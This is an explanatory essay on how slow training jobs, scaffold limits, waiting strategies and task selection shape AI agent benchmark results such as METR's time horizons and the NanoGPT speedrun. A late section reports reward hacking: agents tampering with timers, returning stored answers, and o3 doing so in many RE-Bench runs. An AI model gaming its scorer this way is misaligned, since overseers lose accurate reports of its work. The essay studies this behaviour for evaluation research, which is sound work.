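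*NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, published by the AI company Prime Intellect, includes figures on how many experiments agents run. It covers 153 unaided runs by 18 models on a training speedrun. The aim is to improve the optimizer, the rule that adjusts a model's weights during training, so that a small language model reaches a set quality in fewer steps. The starting version needs 3,290 steps and the human record is 2,600, so an agent that reaches 2,945 has closed half of the gap. The table below shows the run with the best final result for some of the models. The minutes per experiment and the 24-hour percentages are calculated from Prime Intellect's figures.

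| Model | Experiments | Days | Minutes per experiment | Gap closed after 24 hours | Gap closed at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 811 | 8.7 | 15 | 41% | 82% |
| Opus 5 | 292 | 2.9 | 14 | 36% | 54% |
| Opus 4.8 | 427 | 3.0 | 10 | 16% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 963 | 6.1 | 9 | 19% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 509 | 3.4 | 10 | 28% | 34% |
| Sonnet 5 | 213 | 2.0 | 14 | 25% | 27% |

In the listed runs that have a count of experiments, the average time per experiment ranges from about eight minutes to about 15. This range is narrow for models whose results differ by a factor of ten, which suggests that the time per experiment depends largely on how long the training jobs take. The amount of text the models wrote also suggests this. Fable 5 produced about 1,400 tokens (pieces of words) per experiment, which would take less than half a minute to write at an assumed but ordinary speed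 of 50 tokens a second. If its experiments ran one after another, most of the roughly 15 minutes per experiment was spent running them. If some of them overlapped, individual jobs could have taken longer than 15 minutes.

At ten minutes per experiment, an agent gets more than 140 results a day. The speedrun is therefore much closer to the first row of the person-and-agent table, where speed matters a lot, than to research with two-hour jobs.

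The models' ranking depends on when they are compared. After 24 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol Pro and Sonnet 5 were both well ahead of Opus 4.8. By the end of its three days, Opus 4.8 had overtaken both, although Sol Pro had run for slightly longer. Fable 5 made half of its improvement on the first day and needed more than a week for the other half. Prime Intellect picked the runs by how well they ended, so these first-day figures are not typical of each model.

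RE-Bench compares agents with people more evenly than the speedrun or MLE-bench does, because it gave both the same number of hours. The people who set the speedrun record had no time limit, and those who entered the Kaggle competitions behind MLE-bench often had weeks or months. An agent that falls short of them in a day might still do better than a person who also had only a day.

Prime Intellect also compares the models at equal numbers of experiments and at equal numbers of output tokens. Fixing the number of experiments, N, removes any advantage from faster cycles, so the comparison depends only on how much an agent gains from each result. That gain varied a great deal in the full runs, where GPT-5.6 Sol ran more than three times as many experiments as Opus 5 but closed a third less of the gap.

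## The agent's own running time and what it does while a job runs

A slow agent completes fewer experiments within a fixed time budget. Its running time affects its time horizon only when a run hits a limit and fails, because METR's curve is based only on whether each run passed.

### Why METR does not report running times

Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR attributes this mainly to agents taking fewer actions, because they often write working code on the first attempt and have less to look up. Many agents also write code faster, but neither advantage shortens a training job.

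METR doesn't publish exact times because they vary greatly with the agent's setup and with the inference provider, the company whose computers run the model. For example, *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) ran Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on the same tasks in two scaffolds, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, with a different provider for the Codex runs. The model typically took 1.7 times as long in Codex, where it answered 43 of 54 exam questions correctly, compared with 48 in Claude Code.

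Differences between models can be larger. In a preliminary study, the same researchers had agents rebuild programs from scratch. Claude Opus 4.8 took 85 minutes on average, almost five times as long as GPT-5.5, which took 17.5 minutes. Their scores were similar, with Claude's programs passing 65% of the tests and GPT-5.5's passing 61%.

### How a slow job becomes a recorded failure

METR's measurements page gives no figures for its limits on time and tokens. For the suite it used until November 2026, METR expected the full set of roughly 1,000 runs to take about a day in theory, which suggests that no single run could last much longer.

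A time limit can make a task impossible for any agent, for instance when the task needs five two-hour jobs in sequence and the limit is eight hours. Limits can also affect scores on PaperBench, a benchmark in which agents replicate published machine-learning papers. Agents are told that the script reproducing their results may run for up to seven days, but Ofengenden and Andriushchenko gave each script four hours on a faster chip and graded what it had produced by then. Six of the 19 scripts reached the limit, so slow jobs may have lowered some of those scores.

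Waiting can also use up the token limit. Suppose an agent's conversation is 50,000 tokens long, and the agent checks a two-hour job once a minute, adding 200 tokens each time. The checks add only 24,000 tokens of new text, but the model reprocesses the whole conversation at every check, for a total of 7.4 million tokens. If the limit counts this repeated text and the agent has five million tokens left, the run ends after 85 checks, 35 minutes before the job finishes.

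Many scaffolds also limit how long a single command may run. If the scaffold kills commands after ten minutes, a two-hour training run finishes only if the agent launches it in the background. An agent that doesn't work this out may train a much smaller model and miss the pass mark. If the scaffold instead returns control and leaves the command running, the agent has to recognize that the job is still going and come back for the result.

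METR checks after each evaluation whether the model had enough tokens, which should catch some of these failures, but it describes no similar check for the time limit. Such settings can matter as much as the choice of model. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) found that the computing setup alone could change coding scores by more than the few percentage points that often separate leading models.

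### What an agent can do during a job

What an agent can do while a job runs depends on its scaffold. A language model produces a turn of text, the scaffold carries out any tool calls in it, and the model does nothing more until the scaffold calls it again.

| Action | What the scaffold must provide | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Block until the job ends | A tool call that can stay open that long | The agent can do nothing else |
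| Poll, or check repeatedly | Background jobs and a way to read their status | Every check costs a model call |
| Sleep for a set time | A timer that wakes the agent | The job may end long before the agent wakes |
| Suspend until the job ends | Saved state and a signal from the job | More software to build and maintain |
| Start other jobs | Spare hardware and a separate record of each job | Later jobs can't use the first one's result |
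| Work on something else | A reply that lets the conversation continue | The result may make the work useless |
| Stop the job early | Progress logs and a cancel command | A slow starter might have ended well |

*The Agent Board* (2026), which describes a shared task board for agents, compares the costs of waiting. Let T be the length of the wait, p the time between checks and c the cost of one turn. Polling takes n = T/p turns. If each turn also makes every later one more expensive by h, because the conversation has grown, the total is

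cost of polling = nc + h·n(n − 1)/2

In the example above, c is 50,000 tokens, h is 200 and n is 120, which gives the total of 7.4 million tokens. Checking every ten minutes instead cuts n to 12 and the total to about 613,000, but the agent may learn the result up to ten minutes late. Suspending uses about 100,000 tokens however long the job takes, because the agent needs one turn to register for the result and one to resume. Keeping a tool call open takes only one turn, so it uses the fewest tokens for short waits.

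Scaffold developers have reduced how often agents poll in several ways. In *BOXBOX* (2026), where agents revise their own scaffolds, one revision made the command tool wait up to 180 seconds for a command to finish before returning control. This removes most of the extra calls for a three-minute test, but a two-hour job would still take 40 calls. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) reproduces a scaffold's instructions to its model on how long to sleep. For an automated test run of about eight minutes, they recommend two sleeps of roughly 270 seconds instead of repeated sleeps of 60 seconds. The second sleep would end about a minute after the tests finish.

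Suspending the agent requires more machinery. *FAME* (2026) describes a system for running agents on cloud services. The scaffold saves the agent's memory and its place in the task, then shuts the agent down, so the agent uses no computing time during the wait. When the long-running tool finishes, it sends its result to an address that restarts the agent from the saved state.

Common interfaces to language models require a reply to every tool call before the conversation can continue, so running a tool in the background is often not enough to let an agent keep working during a job. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) recommends sending the model an interim reply saying that the job is still running and that the result will come later. The agent can then write code or launch more jobs. Developers can also provide one tool that submits a job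 and another that reports its status, but then the agent has to decide when to check.

### Whether agents can keep track of time

To choose well among these options, an agent needs some idea of how much time has passed, how long a job will take and how much time is left. A language model has no internal clock, so it has to infer elapsed time from the text in its context or check the time with a tool.

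Current agents estimate elapsed time well when they have evidence of it. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked three models how long they had taken on 23 finished tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol's estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.07 when it could see the ordinary session record. When the researchers removed timestamps and other clues, the factor rose to 5.4 for Sol and was about 2.6 for Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. Most of Sol's and Astra's error came from exam questions, and all three models were within a factor of about two when those were excluded.

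Models' forecasts of their own running time are worse. On AgentTime's 222 tasks, the median forecast was 15 minutes for all three models, but the median running time was 13 minutes for Fable 5.1, ten for Astra and six for Sol. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 2.6 to 3.8, and most were too high. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) found the same bias in older models. On 68 short tasks, GPT-5's median estimate was six times the actual time. GPT-5 also seemed to judge duration by apparent difficulty. When Garikaparthi chose pairs in which the harder-looking task finished sooner, the model correctly identified the longer task in only two of 11 cases.

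These studies asked agents to forecast their own running time, which is harder than forecasting a training job. An agent can time the start of a training job and extrapolate. If the first 100 of 10,000 equal steps take 36 seconds, the full run will take about an hour. But the agent also has to leave time for its own work afterwards, and overestimating that time can lead it to cut training short unnecessarily. Suppose three hours remain and the agent needs 20 minutes to finish up but expects to need an hour. It will then limit its last training run to two hours, when the run could have lasted two hours and 40 minutes.

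The main AgentTime experiment tested whether agents could work for a requested time. Each agent attempted each task three times, with a different requested time for each attempt. The requests ranged from about a minute to 60 hours. A timer outside the agent's environment timed each run. In the table, a run counts as on time if its length was within 5% of the request.

| Agent | On time | Typical error factor | Increase in running time when asked for 16 times as long |
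|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 1.18 | 12.1-fold |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 1.77 | 5.0-fold |
| Fable 5.1 | 4% | 2.86 | 1.9-fold |

When asked to work for a set time, Fable 5.1 mostly worked for as long as it estimated the task needed. It usually ran over the shortest time requested for a task and stopped early on the longest, typically after about 30% of the requested time. The requested time affected how long it worked much more on open-ended tasks, which are closer to machine-learning research. On one programming contest problem, it worked for 3.6, 12 and 61 minutes when asked to work for 10, 40 and 150. Stopping this early would leave much of a benchmark's fixed budget unused.

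Even Astra would have some trouble with hard deadlines. Of its 247 runs that missed the 5% window, 226 were late. Most were only slightly late, but a slightly late submission can score zero if the benchmark stops the run at the deadline. However, AgentTime asked agents to work for a full period rather than finish before a cutoff, and agents may be more careful when they know that lateness counts against them.

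Showing agents the time can help. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), negotiating agents nearly always reached a deal when the limit was a number of turns. With a wall-clock limit, they often did much better if they could see the remaining time. A scaffold could easily show it by adding it to every tool result. But seeing the time may not be enough. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) tested whether agents fetch fresh information when what they have may be out of date, and the agents still made mistakes even with timestamps.

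### Whether agents wait well

*SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) measures how well agents wait for events they can't speed up. Its 100 tasks take place on simulated websites where events happen on a schedule. In one task, the agent has to watch a jobs page and apply when a position mentions a certain skill. In 20 of the tasks, the event the agent is waiting for never happens, and an agent that claims to have seen it fails.

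The researchers compared a tool that sleeps for a chosen time with one that watches the page and wakes the agent when the page's content changes. When they stretched the tasks to 40 minutes, GPT-5.4 completed 56% with the sleep tool and 69% with the watching tool. Using the sleep tool also cost almost ten times as much, at $4.65 compared with $0.48. A training job should be easier to watch than a website, because the scaffold can detect when the program exits.

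Agents can also wait unnecessarily. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko examined 49 of Astra's on-time runs on tasks other than exam questions. In 11, the agent was still changing its result near the end or had a job running that it needed. In 24, it was checking earlier work, and in the other 14, it slept after it appeared to have finished. A reader could not tell these groups apart from a log of only the start and end times.

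The extra time often had little value. The longest time requested for a task was typically 16 times the shortest, but it raised the score on only about a quarter of tasks. Many of the tasks were exam questions or other work with a clear end, where there is little to do after finding the answer.

SentinelBench and AgentTime provide little evidence about long training jobs. SentinelBench's agents watched websites, and only five of AgentTime's 222 tasks came from PaperBench and PostTrainBench, where agents often have to train models. Researchers have still done little to test whether agents fill a two-hour training run with useful work.

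### Ten jobs in a row or ten at once

Suppose two agents attempt a task that METR has labelled as eight hours long. Each agent runs ten one-hour training jobs, each on one graphics processor (GPU). Preparing a job takes three minutes and reading its result takes one minute. The first agent runs the jobs in sequence and uses each result to choose the next experiment. The second prepares all ten jobs, launches them together and reads the results afterwards. Both reach the same score, above the pass mark.

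The sequential agent takes 10 × (3 + 60 + 1) = 640 minutes. The parallel agent takes 30 + 60 + 10 = 100 minutes. The table also includes two variations that are assumed to reach the same score. In one, the agent runs two batches of five jobs. In the other, it runs the jobs in sequence but stops five after 15 minutes because their early results look poor.

| Plan | Wall-clock time | GPU-hours used | Most GPUs at once | Chances to change direction |
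|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten in sequence | 10 h 40 min | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Ten in sequence, five stopped early | 6 h 55 min | 6.25 | 1 | 9 |
| Two batches of five | 2 h 40 min | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| Ten in parallel | 1 h 40 min | 10 | 10 | 0 |

All four plans add the same success to METR's data, so they have the same effect on the agent's horizon. The parallel plan is 6.4 times as fast as the sequential one and uses the same amount of computing. It may still cost more, because its ten GPUs sit idle while the agent prepares and reads. If the agent has to reserve them for the entire run, it pays for 16.7 GPU-hours, compared with 10.7 for the sequential agent's single GPU.

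With an eight-hour limit on the run, the sequential agent would complete only seven experiments, and METR would record a failure if the agent needed the tenth to reach the pass mark. The same agent would finish within the limit if it stopped five jobs early. The difference in horizon would then come from how the agents scheduled their jobs, even if they were equally good at designing experiments.

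The schedule also affects the human label. Using the earlier figure of 40 active minutes per experiment, a baseliner would take 16 hours and 40 minutes to run the ten jobs in sequence, but seven hours and 40 minutes to run them in parallel. The number of GPUs METR provides could therefore change a task's length by more than a factor of two.

Equal scores are also less likely when experiments build on one another, because the parallel agent has to choose all ten before seeing any results. That works well for trying ten learning rates, but poorly if the third experiment makes sense only after the second has failed. If ten independent jobs are enough, much of the task can be split up, and METR tries to avoid tasks like that.

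### What a benchmark would have to log

A start time, an end time and a score are not enough to tell these plans apart. A benchmark that wanted to make waiting visible would have to record:

- when each model call and tool call starts and ends
- when each job enters a queue, starts running and ends, and on what hardware
- whether a job finished, crashed, hit a time-out or was cancelled by the agent
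- how many tokens the agent spends on checking jobs
- when the best result so far last improved
- whether the run ended because the agent submitted its work or because it hit a limit

With these records, an evaluator could divide the wall-clock time of a run as follows:

T = A + J − O + I

A is the time the agent spends working, and J is the time during which at least one job is running. O is the overlap, when the agent works while a job runs, and I is the time when neither is happening. For the sequential agent above, A is 40 minutes, J is 600 minutes, and O and I are both zero. If the agent spent 20 minutes of the training time preparing later experiments, O would be 20 minutes and the run would take 620 minutes. Oversleeping and queue time add to I, so they are easy to separate from the jobs' running time.

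Existing benchmarks record parts of this. AgentTime's external timer prevents agents from changing their recorded running time, and the benchmark distinguishes runs that researchers cut off from runs that the agent ended. SentinelBench measures how quickly an agent reacts after the event it is waiting for. But as Ofengenden and Andriushchenko point out, a gap in an agent's visible output doesn't prove that it has stopped reasoning. The start and end times of model calls would show whether it has.

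METR needs a similar record for human baseliners, because a person may be planning the next experiment while nothing happens on the screen. With both records, METR could compare people and agents separately on active time and wall-clock time.

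## Whether and why agents score best when feedback is fast

AI agents have had some of their clearest successes in AI research on problems where a program can score each attempt. METR (2026) gave examples in an April note of systems that had contributed without human help. AlphaEvolve and TTT-Discover sped up GPU kernels, the small programs that run calculations on graphics processors, and autoresearch found speedups for nanochat, a small language-model project.

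An agent working on a kernel learns within seconds whether a change helped. It also gets an exact number, uses very little compute to get it, and can usually assume that its user wants a faster kernel. Any of these advantages could explain why agents do well on such problems. The explanation matters because research with long jobs often gives an exact number too, but slowly.

### Four properties of feedback

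The table compares three ways of finding out whether an idea works. The loss in the middle column is a model's prediction error, so lower is better. The costs assume $3 an hour for a GPU and $150 an hour for a person.

| Property | Timing a GPU kernel | Loss after a two-hour training run | A colleague's opinion of an idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latency | Ten seconds | Two hours | Ten minutes |
| Clarity | One number | One number | Open to interpretation |
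| Cost | Under a cent on one GPU | $48 on eight GPUs | $25 of the colleague's time |
| Agreement with the real goal | Good, if the kernel's output is correct | Partial, if the goal is to improve a much larger model | Depends on the colleague |

How quickly feedback arrives doesn't determine how clear it is. A colleague may reply within minutes that an idea is interesting but might not scale, which doesn't tell the researcher whether to go ahead. A two-hour training run produces a number that the researcher can compare with the last one. If an agent optimizes kernels well but makes poor use of a colleague's comments, the reason is probably clarity, since both kinds of feedback arrive quickly. Comparing kernels with training runs tests latency better, but a run in this example also costs thousands of times as much as a kernel timing.

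Researchers often accept a test that matches their real goal less closely in order to get results sooner. In a July note on AI spending, METR (2026) pointed out that the effect of a new pretraining method on a leading model may not be clear until a company has spent millions of dollars on training. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Researchers test new pretraining methods on small models first because those runs are faster and cheaper, but a method that helps a small model may not help a large one.

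Random variation can also turn fast feedback into slow feedback. Suppose a researcher runs the old and new versions of a training script n times each and compares the average times. If single runs vary with a standard deviation of s, the difference between the averages has a standard error of s√(2/n). For a real improvement of size d to equal two standard errors, the researcher needs

n = 8s²/d²

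runs of each version. METR's July note describes agents working on the main NanoGPT speedrun, in which the goal is the shortest training time. Their starting version took 85.56 seconds to train. If the random variation is as large as the improvement, a reliable comparison takes 16 runs, or about 23 minutes on one machine. If the improvement is half as large, it takes 64 runs and about 91 minutes.

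An agent that doesn't repeat its measurements can mistake noise for progress. If it tries 100 changes that do nothing and keeps the best time, that time will on average look about 2.5 standard deviations better than the starting version. With 1,000 useless changes, the apparent gain grows to about 3.2 standard deviations. This seems to have happened to GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 in METR's runs. Both recorded better and better times, but METR found no improvement over the starting version when it retested their final scripts. Fast feedback let these models run many experiments, which gave them more chances to mistake a lucky time for an improvement.

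### Agents on messy, costly and judgment-based tasks

Kwa and colleagues examined the clarity of feedback along with other features of messy work. They gave each HCAST and RE-Bench task a messiness score, which is the number of features it has from a list of 16, such as a limited resource, an unfamiliar situation or an environment that changes while the agent works. The average score was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. The researchers thought that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

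On HCAST, each extra point lowered success by about 8 percentage points compared with what a task's length would predict. With a slope of 1, METR's curve predicts a fall from 50% to 42% when a task becomes 39% longer. Three extra points lowered success by about 24 percentage points, as much as making the task 2.9 times as long would.

The same straight line can't hold for much messier work. A research paper with a messiness score of 9 is 5.8 points messier than the average task, so the line predicts that an agent with a 50% chance on the average task would have a 3% chance of writing the paper. At a score of 15, the predicted chance is below zero. METR had no tasks in this range, so its data don't show where the relationship stops being linear.

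Messiness explained about a quarter of the variation in success that remained after accounting for task length (an R² of 0.25). Unclear feedback is only part of messiness, so its own share could be much smaller. Contractors who read through agents' attempts at several groups of tasks also noticed that agents struggled without clear feedback loops, or when they had to go looking for information. But unclear feedback is a different problem from slow feedback, and a task with a precise goal and a two-hour training run could have a low messiness score.

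In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues found that agents did somewhat worse on expensive tasks than on cheaper ones that take people the same amount of time. In its July note, METR defines cost as the total dollars spent on human labour, the agent's tokens and computing for experiments. If the November comparison uses the same definition, an expensive task isn't necessarily a slow one. At $3 per GPU-hour, a ten-minute job on 1,000 GPUs costs $500, while a 24-hour job on one GPU costs $72. The November result would be evidence about waiting only if the more expensive tasks also had slower jobs.

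Kinniment and colleagues also found that agents had weaker judgment than experts when clear and fast feedback was missing. METR's judgment tasks mainly lacked clear feedback rather than fast feedback. According to Newsroom America, models had to design evaluations and score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people at scoring the arguments. A program couldn't score either kind of work, however long the agent waited. The results therefore don't show how well agents use clear feedback that arrives late.

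### Testing delay by itself

None of these comparisons changes the delay while keeping the task, the scoring and the number of attempts the same, so they don't isolate the effect of delay. SentinelBench made agents wait longer, but they were watching for outside events rather than getting feedback on their own work.

*Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* tests several related properties on METR's tasks. The analyst had GPT-5.4 enter each HCAST and RE-Bench task's environment and answer roughly 25 questions about it, most of them yes-or-no. One was whether an agent could check its exact score easily and as often as needed. Another was whether it could "hill-climb", or improve its score in small steps without abandoning a partly working solution. The analyst then compared the answers with how much Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex exceeded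 or fell short of the performance their time-horizon curves predicted.

The results were mostly null. Before the full analysis, the analyst picked the three properties that seemed most promising, all combinations that included easy checking or the use of known approaches. Their effects were small, and one was the opposite of what the analyst expected. In the wider set, the only property that stood out, and only barely, was whether an agent could solve the task by combining approaches it already knew. The analyst still believes that agents are much stronger on some kinds of task than others, and blames the null result mostly on the limits of the data and method. The confidence intervals were wide enough that real effects are still possible. Even so, the result is a reason to doubt that easy checking explains much of the variation within METR's suite.

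An experiment on latency could use tasks that a program scores in seconds and delay each score by a set time, such as two hours. The agents would have to be unable to calculate the scores themselves, or they could get around the delay. One group with delayed scores would get as many hours as agents with instant scores, and another would get as many scores, however long they took to arrive.

If delay hurts only because it leaves time for fewer attempts, only the group with equal hours would do worse. If the group with equal scores also did worse, delay would be hurting for some other reason. For example, an agent might use up its tokens checking for the result or forget why it had run the experiment.

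Such an experiment would be practical. Each group would need about 390 independent runs to give the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall in success from 50% to 40%. Three groups would need about 1,200 runs, slightly fewer than the roughly 1,360 that METR made with each agent for its 2025 paper (about eight attempts at each of 170 tasks). The real number would be higher because repeated runs on the same task are not fully independent. The delayed runs would take much longer, but the agents would be idle for most of that time.

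### More attempts and less need for judgment

The simplest explanation is that fast feedback gives an agent more attempts in the same time. In the earlier example of an eight-hour budget, an agent completed 96 experiment cycles with one-minute jobs and three with two-hour jobs. If each cycle has an independent 5% chance of finding a good solution, the agent's chance of finding at least one is 99% with the short jobs and 14% with the long ones.

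The UK AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* shows that raising the limit on how much computing an agent may use changes its measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks it can solve, and how fast the best models appear to improve. An evaluation that stops an agent early because its jobs are slow could therefore underestimate the agent's capability, just as one with a tight token limit could.

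Extra attempts would help a person too. Explaining why fast feedback helps agents in particular requires comparing the judgment of agents and people, meaning their ability to predict which experiments are worth running. An agent with weak judgment can compensate by trying many ideas and keeping the one that scores best, but only when each attempt is quick.

Suppose the person has much better judgment than the agent, so that each of the person's cycles has a 30% chance of finding a good solution, compared with 5% for the agent. The table uses the cycle counts from the earlier example, in which the agent needs four minutes of active time per cycle and the person needs 40.

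| Job time | Agent's cycles | Agent's chance of success | Person's cycles | Person's chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 96 | 99% | 11 | 98% |
| 10 minutes | 34 | 83% | 9 | 96% |
| 30 minutes | 14 | 51% | 6 | 88% |
| 1 hour | 7 | 30% | 4 | 76% |
| 2 hours | 3 | 14% | 3 | 66% |
| 4 hours | 1 | 5% | 1 | 30% |

With one-minute jobs, the agent and the person are almost equally likely to succeed, so a benchmark would show almost no sign of the person's better judgment. With two-hour jobs, the person is more than four times as likely to succeed. Slow feedback puts the agent at a disadvantage here only because its judgment is worse. With equal judgment, it would always be at least as likely to succeed as the person, because it always completes at least as many cycles.

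The table assumes that the chances stay the same from one attempt to the next, but agents seem to run out of ideas that work. According to METR's July note, agents do better than people on small budgets and fall behind on large ones. METR uses a model of apple picking to explain why someone whose agent beats a human for $1,000 couldn't simply run the agent twice and get twice the gain. An agent limited to certain kinds of improvement soon picks all the apples it can reach, leaving few for a second run.

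A small change to the probability formula captures this. Let u be the share of problems the agent can't solve however often it tries, q its chance of success per attempt on the others, and N the number of attempts. Its overall chance of success is then

P = (1 − u)(1 − (1 − q)^N)

If u is 40% and q is 5%, three attempts give a 9% chance of success and 96 attempts give just under 60%. Doubling that to 192 attempts adds less than half a percentage point. Cunningham (2026), in *Expenditure on Agents*, similarly describes real tasks as ones that agents can either do more cheaply than people or can't do at all, with few in between. Where this holds, faster feedback helps an agent reach its limit sooner but does little to raise the limit.

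The NanoGPT speedrun shows that fast feedback alone isn't enough for agents to score well. METR measured each agent's expenditure horizon, the budget at which a human would make as much progress as the agent. After interviewing two prolific contributors to the speedrun, it estimated that people need about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500, for each 1% improvement. METR spent more than $10,000 running six agents with constant access to powerful hardware. Their expenditure horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000. At the estimated human rate, $3,000 buys a 1.2% improvement, or about one second of the original training time.

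People therefore remained the better value for larger budgets, even though each training run took less than two minutes. The speedrun is an unusually hard test because contributors had already found most of the easy improvements. The strongest models METR mentions, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, are no longer the best available. Fable 5 got about twice as far as Opus 4.8 on the optimizer speedrun.

Cheap attempts also matter because experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost of most of METR's runs. METR thinks its setup was inefficient because the agents always had hardware available and so ran more experiments than they needed. An agent that chose its experiments better could make the same progress for less money. On a problem where each experiment takes two hours, it would also save most of the elapsed time.

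### Training on tasks that a program can check

Agents may also do well with fast feedback because developers train them on problems that provide it. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, and training makes the choices that led to high scores more likely. This works best when a program can score attempts quickly and reliably. Newsroom America, summarizing an article in MIT Technology Review, notes that reinforcement learning is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

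Slow scoring can greatly increase the computing time needed to train a model. Suppose a developer collects 1,000 attempts before each update to the model. If each attempt takes ten seconds to score, scoring all of them takes 2.8 machine-hours. If each needs a two-hour training run, scoring takes 2,000 machine-hours. Running the jobs in parallel can shorten the wait to two hours per update but doesn't reduce the computing bill.

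Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* provides some support for this explanation. Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three measures that mostly cover programming and mathematics, where developers have focused their training and a program can easily check the answers. Progress did not speed up in the same way on the version of the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML V2 that gives models no external tools. Epoch AI suggests this may be because developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on that setup. Since a program can easily score WeirdML too, similar training may matter more than fast scoring during the test. This evidence is weak because Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data for detecting a change in pace.

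This explanation predicts a different result in the experiment with delayed scores. A model that learned to program through millions of quickly scored attempts would get fewer attempts if each score took two hours, but it would still write good code and avoid common mistakes. If training is the main explanation, agents would do well on familiar kinds of work even with slow feedback, and less well on unfamiliar work even with instant feedback. If the number of attempts is the main explanation, delay would cause most of the drop in performance on both kinds of work.

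Some of the strongest results come from tasks that combine familiar work with an exact goal. Cotra points to agents that wrote a web browser or a C compiler, or ported a very large game, work that would have taken people weeks or months. The results weren't perfect, but they were better than the agents' measured horizons would have suggested. In each case, a detailed specification or existing program defined what the result should do. METR has similarly observed that agents do better on MirrorCode, another set of programming tasks, than on its time-horizon suite. It suggests the reason could be the precise specifications, training on similar tasks, or both.

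The analyst of METR's tasks reached a similar view after reading agents' attempts, despite the null results. Their best guess is that agents do well when a task resembles their training or when they can improve a solution in small steps. Tasks that allow small improvements are probably common in training, so the two explanations are hard to tell apart. Fast feedback helps agents make these improvements, but they can also make them slowly, as long as each result shows clearly whether the last step helped.

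### Benchmarks made of easily scored tasks

Benchmark designers have the same reasons as developers to prefer problems that a program can score. All 170 tasks in METR's 2025 paper had automatic scoring, and METR still describes its tasks as self-contained and well-specified, with clear success criteria. Such tasks let researchers run each agent many times and compare models fairly. High scores on these benchmarks therefore come mostly from the kind of work at which agents may be strongest.

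METR faced the same trade-off when it chose a problem for its expenditure horizon. It wanted a problem that resembled leading AI research but also had a well-defined score, allowed regular progress and took few resources to check. METR warns that these requirements simplify the problem and could make agents look more useful than they are. OpenAI has seen signs of this too, reporting weaker results on its employees' real tasks than on METR's more checkable ones.

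Choosing tasks this way can explain why people see so many good results on fast tasks, but not why an agent would do better on a fast task than on a slow one. It can also explain why the effect of slow feedback is hard to measure, since a benchmark has little variation to estimate it from when nearly all its tasks have quick, clear scores.

A standard formula from statistics shows how much this can hide. Let R be the correlation between feedback speed and agents' success across all research tasks, and k the spread of feedback speeds in the benchmark divided by the spread across all tasks. If the designers selected tasks by feedback speed alone, the correlation within the benchmark is

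r = Rk / √(1 − R² + R²k²)

If R is 0.6 and k is 0.4, r is 0.29, so feedback speed would explain 36% of the variation in success across all research but only 8% within the benchmark. The analyst who tested METR's tasks similarly attributes the null result to all the tasks being software problems with automatic scoring.

METR cautions that people are more likely to publish AI's successes in research than its failures, which makes it hard to generalize from published examples. A kernel that runs 20% faster is easy to announce because anyone with the right hardware can check it. But if an agent's research idea needs months of experiments to confirm, even a success may not be published for a long time.

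### Agents that exploit the scorer

An agent can sometimes get a high score without doing what the task's designer intended, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a kernel can appear to run faster if its code interferes with the timer or returns a stored answer instead of computing it. The feedback is then fast, clear and easy to get, but it no longer measures progress toward the real goal.

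METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports reward hacking in 0.7% of OpenAI o3's runs on HCAST. Reward hacking was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, which implies a rate of about 30%. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually did it in every run. If METR ran all seven RE-Bench tasks equally often, the other six would still have averaged about 18%.

METR's suggested explanation is that the model could see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, which made the function easier to bypass and may also have put the idea of bypassing it in the model's context. METR adds that RE-Bench tasks may be harder and that it used a different scaffold for them. None of these explanations depends on how quickly scores arrive. Fast scores can still make exploitation easier, because an agent that gets a score in seconds can try many tricks, while one that waits two hours for each score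 could test only a few a day.

Reward hacking probably does little to inflate METR's time horizons, because METR scores a run as zero when it detects cheating. Suppose 30% of an agent's RE-Bench runs involved reward hacking and METR caught 90% of them. The missed cases could add at most three percentage points to the pass rate. The caught cases could lower it by up to 27 points if the agent would otherwise have passed honestly. Cheating could therefore make the agent look worse at quickly scored tasks than it is. On a benchmark without such checks, cheating would make the agent look better than it is.

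Agents can also do better on a particular scorer without cheating. *How to game the METR plot* argues that luck or overfitting on the long RE-Bench tasks could raise a model's horizon. Overfitting here means getting better at those particular tasks without getting better at other work. METR faces the same uncertainty with the NanoGPT speedrun, because OpenAI and Anthropic haven't disclosed whether they train on it.

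The speedrun also has a gap between score and goal, though a milder one. METR estimates that even for the best-performing models, only about 70% of the agents' contributions would meet the maintainer's standards for inclusion. The rest may have improved the time in ways the maintainer wouldn't accept. A researcher who relied on the timer alone would overestimate how much usable work the agents had done.

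### Whether agents are catching up on messier and costlier work

However, agents have been improving about as fast on messier tasks as on tidier ones. Kwa and colleagues found that success rates on tasks that take people less than an hour had risen by 40 percentage points since January 2023 in both the messier and tidier halves. They found no plateau or much slower trend in the messier half. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues found that progress had also been about as fast on costlier tasks.

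Equal gains in percentage points can correspond to different amounts of horizon growth. On METR's curve with a slope of 1, the horizon grows sixfold when the success rate rises from 40% to 80%, and more than 15-fold when it rises from 5% to 45%. If messier tasks started from lower success rates, as seems likely, the same gain in percentage points could mean faster horizon growth on them.

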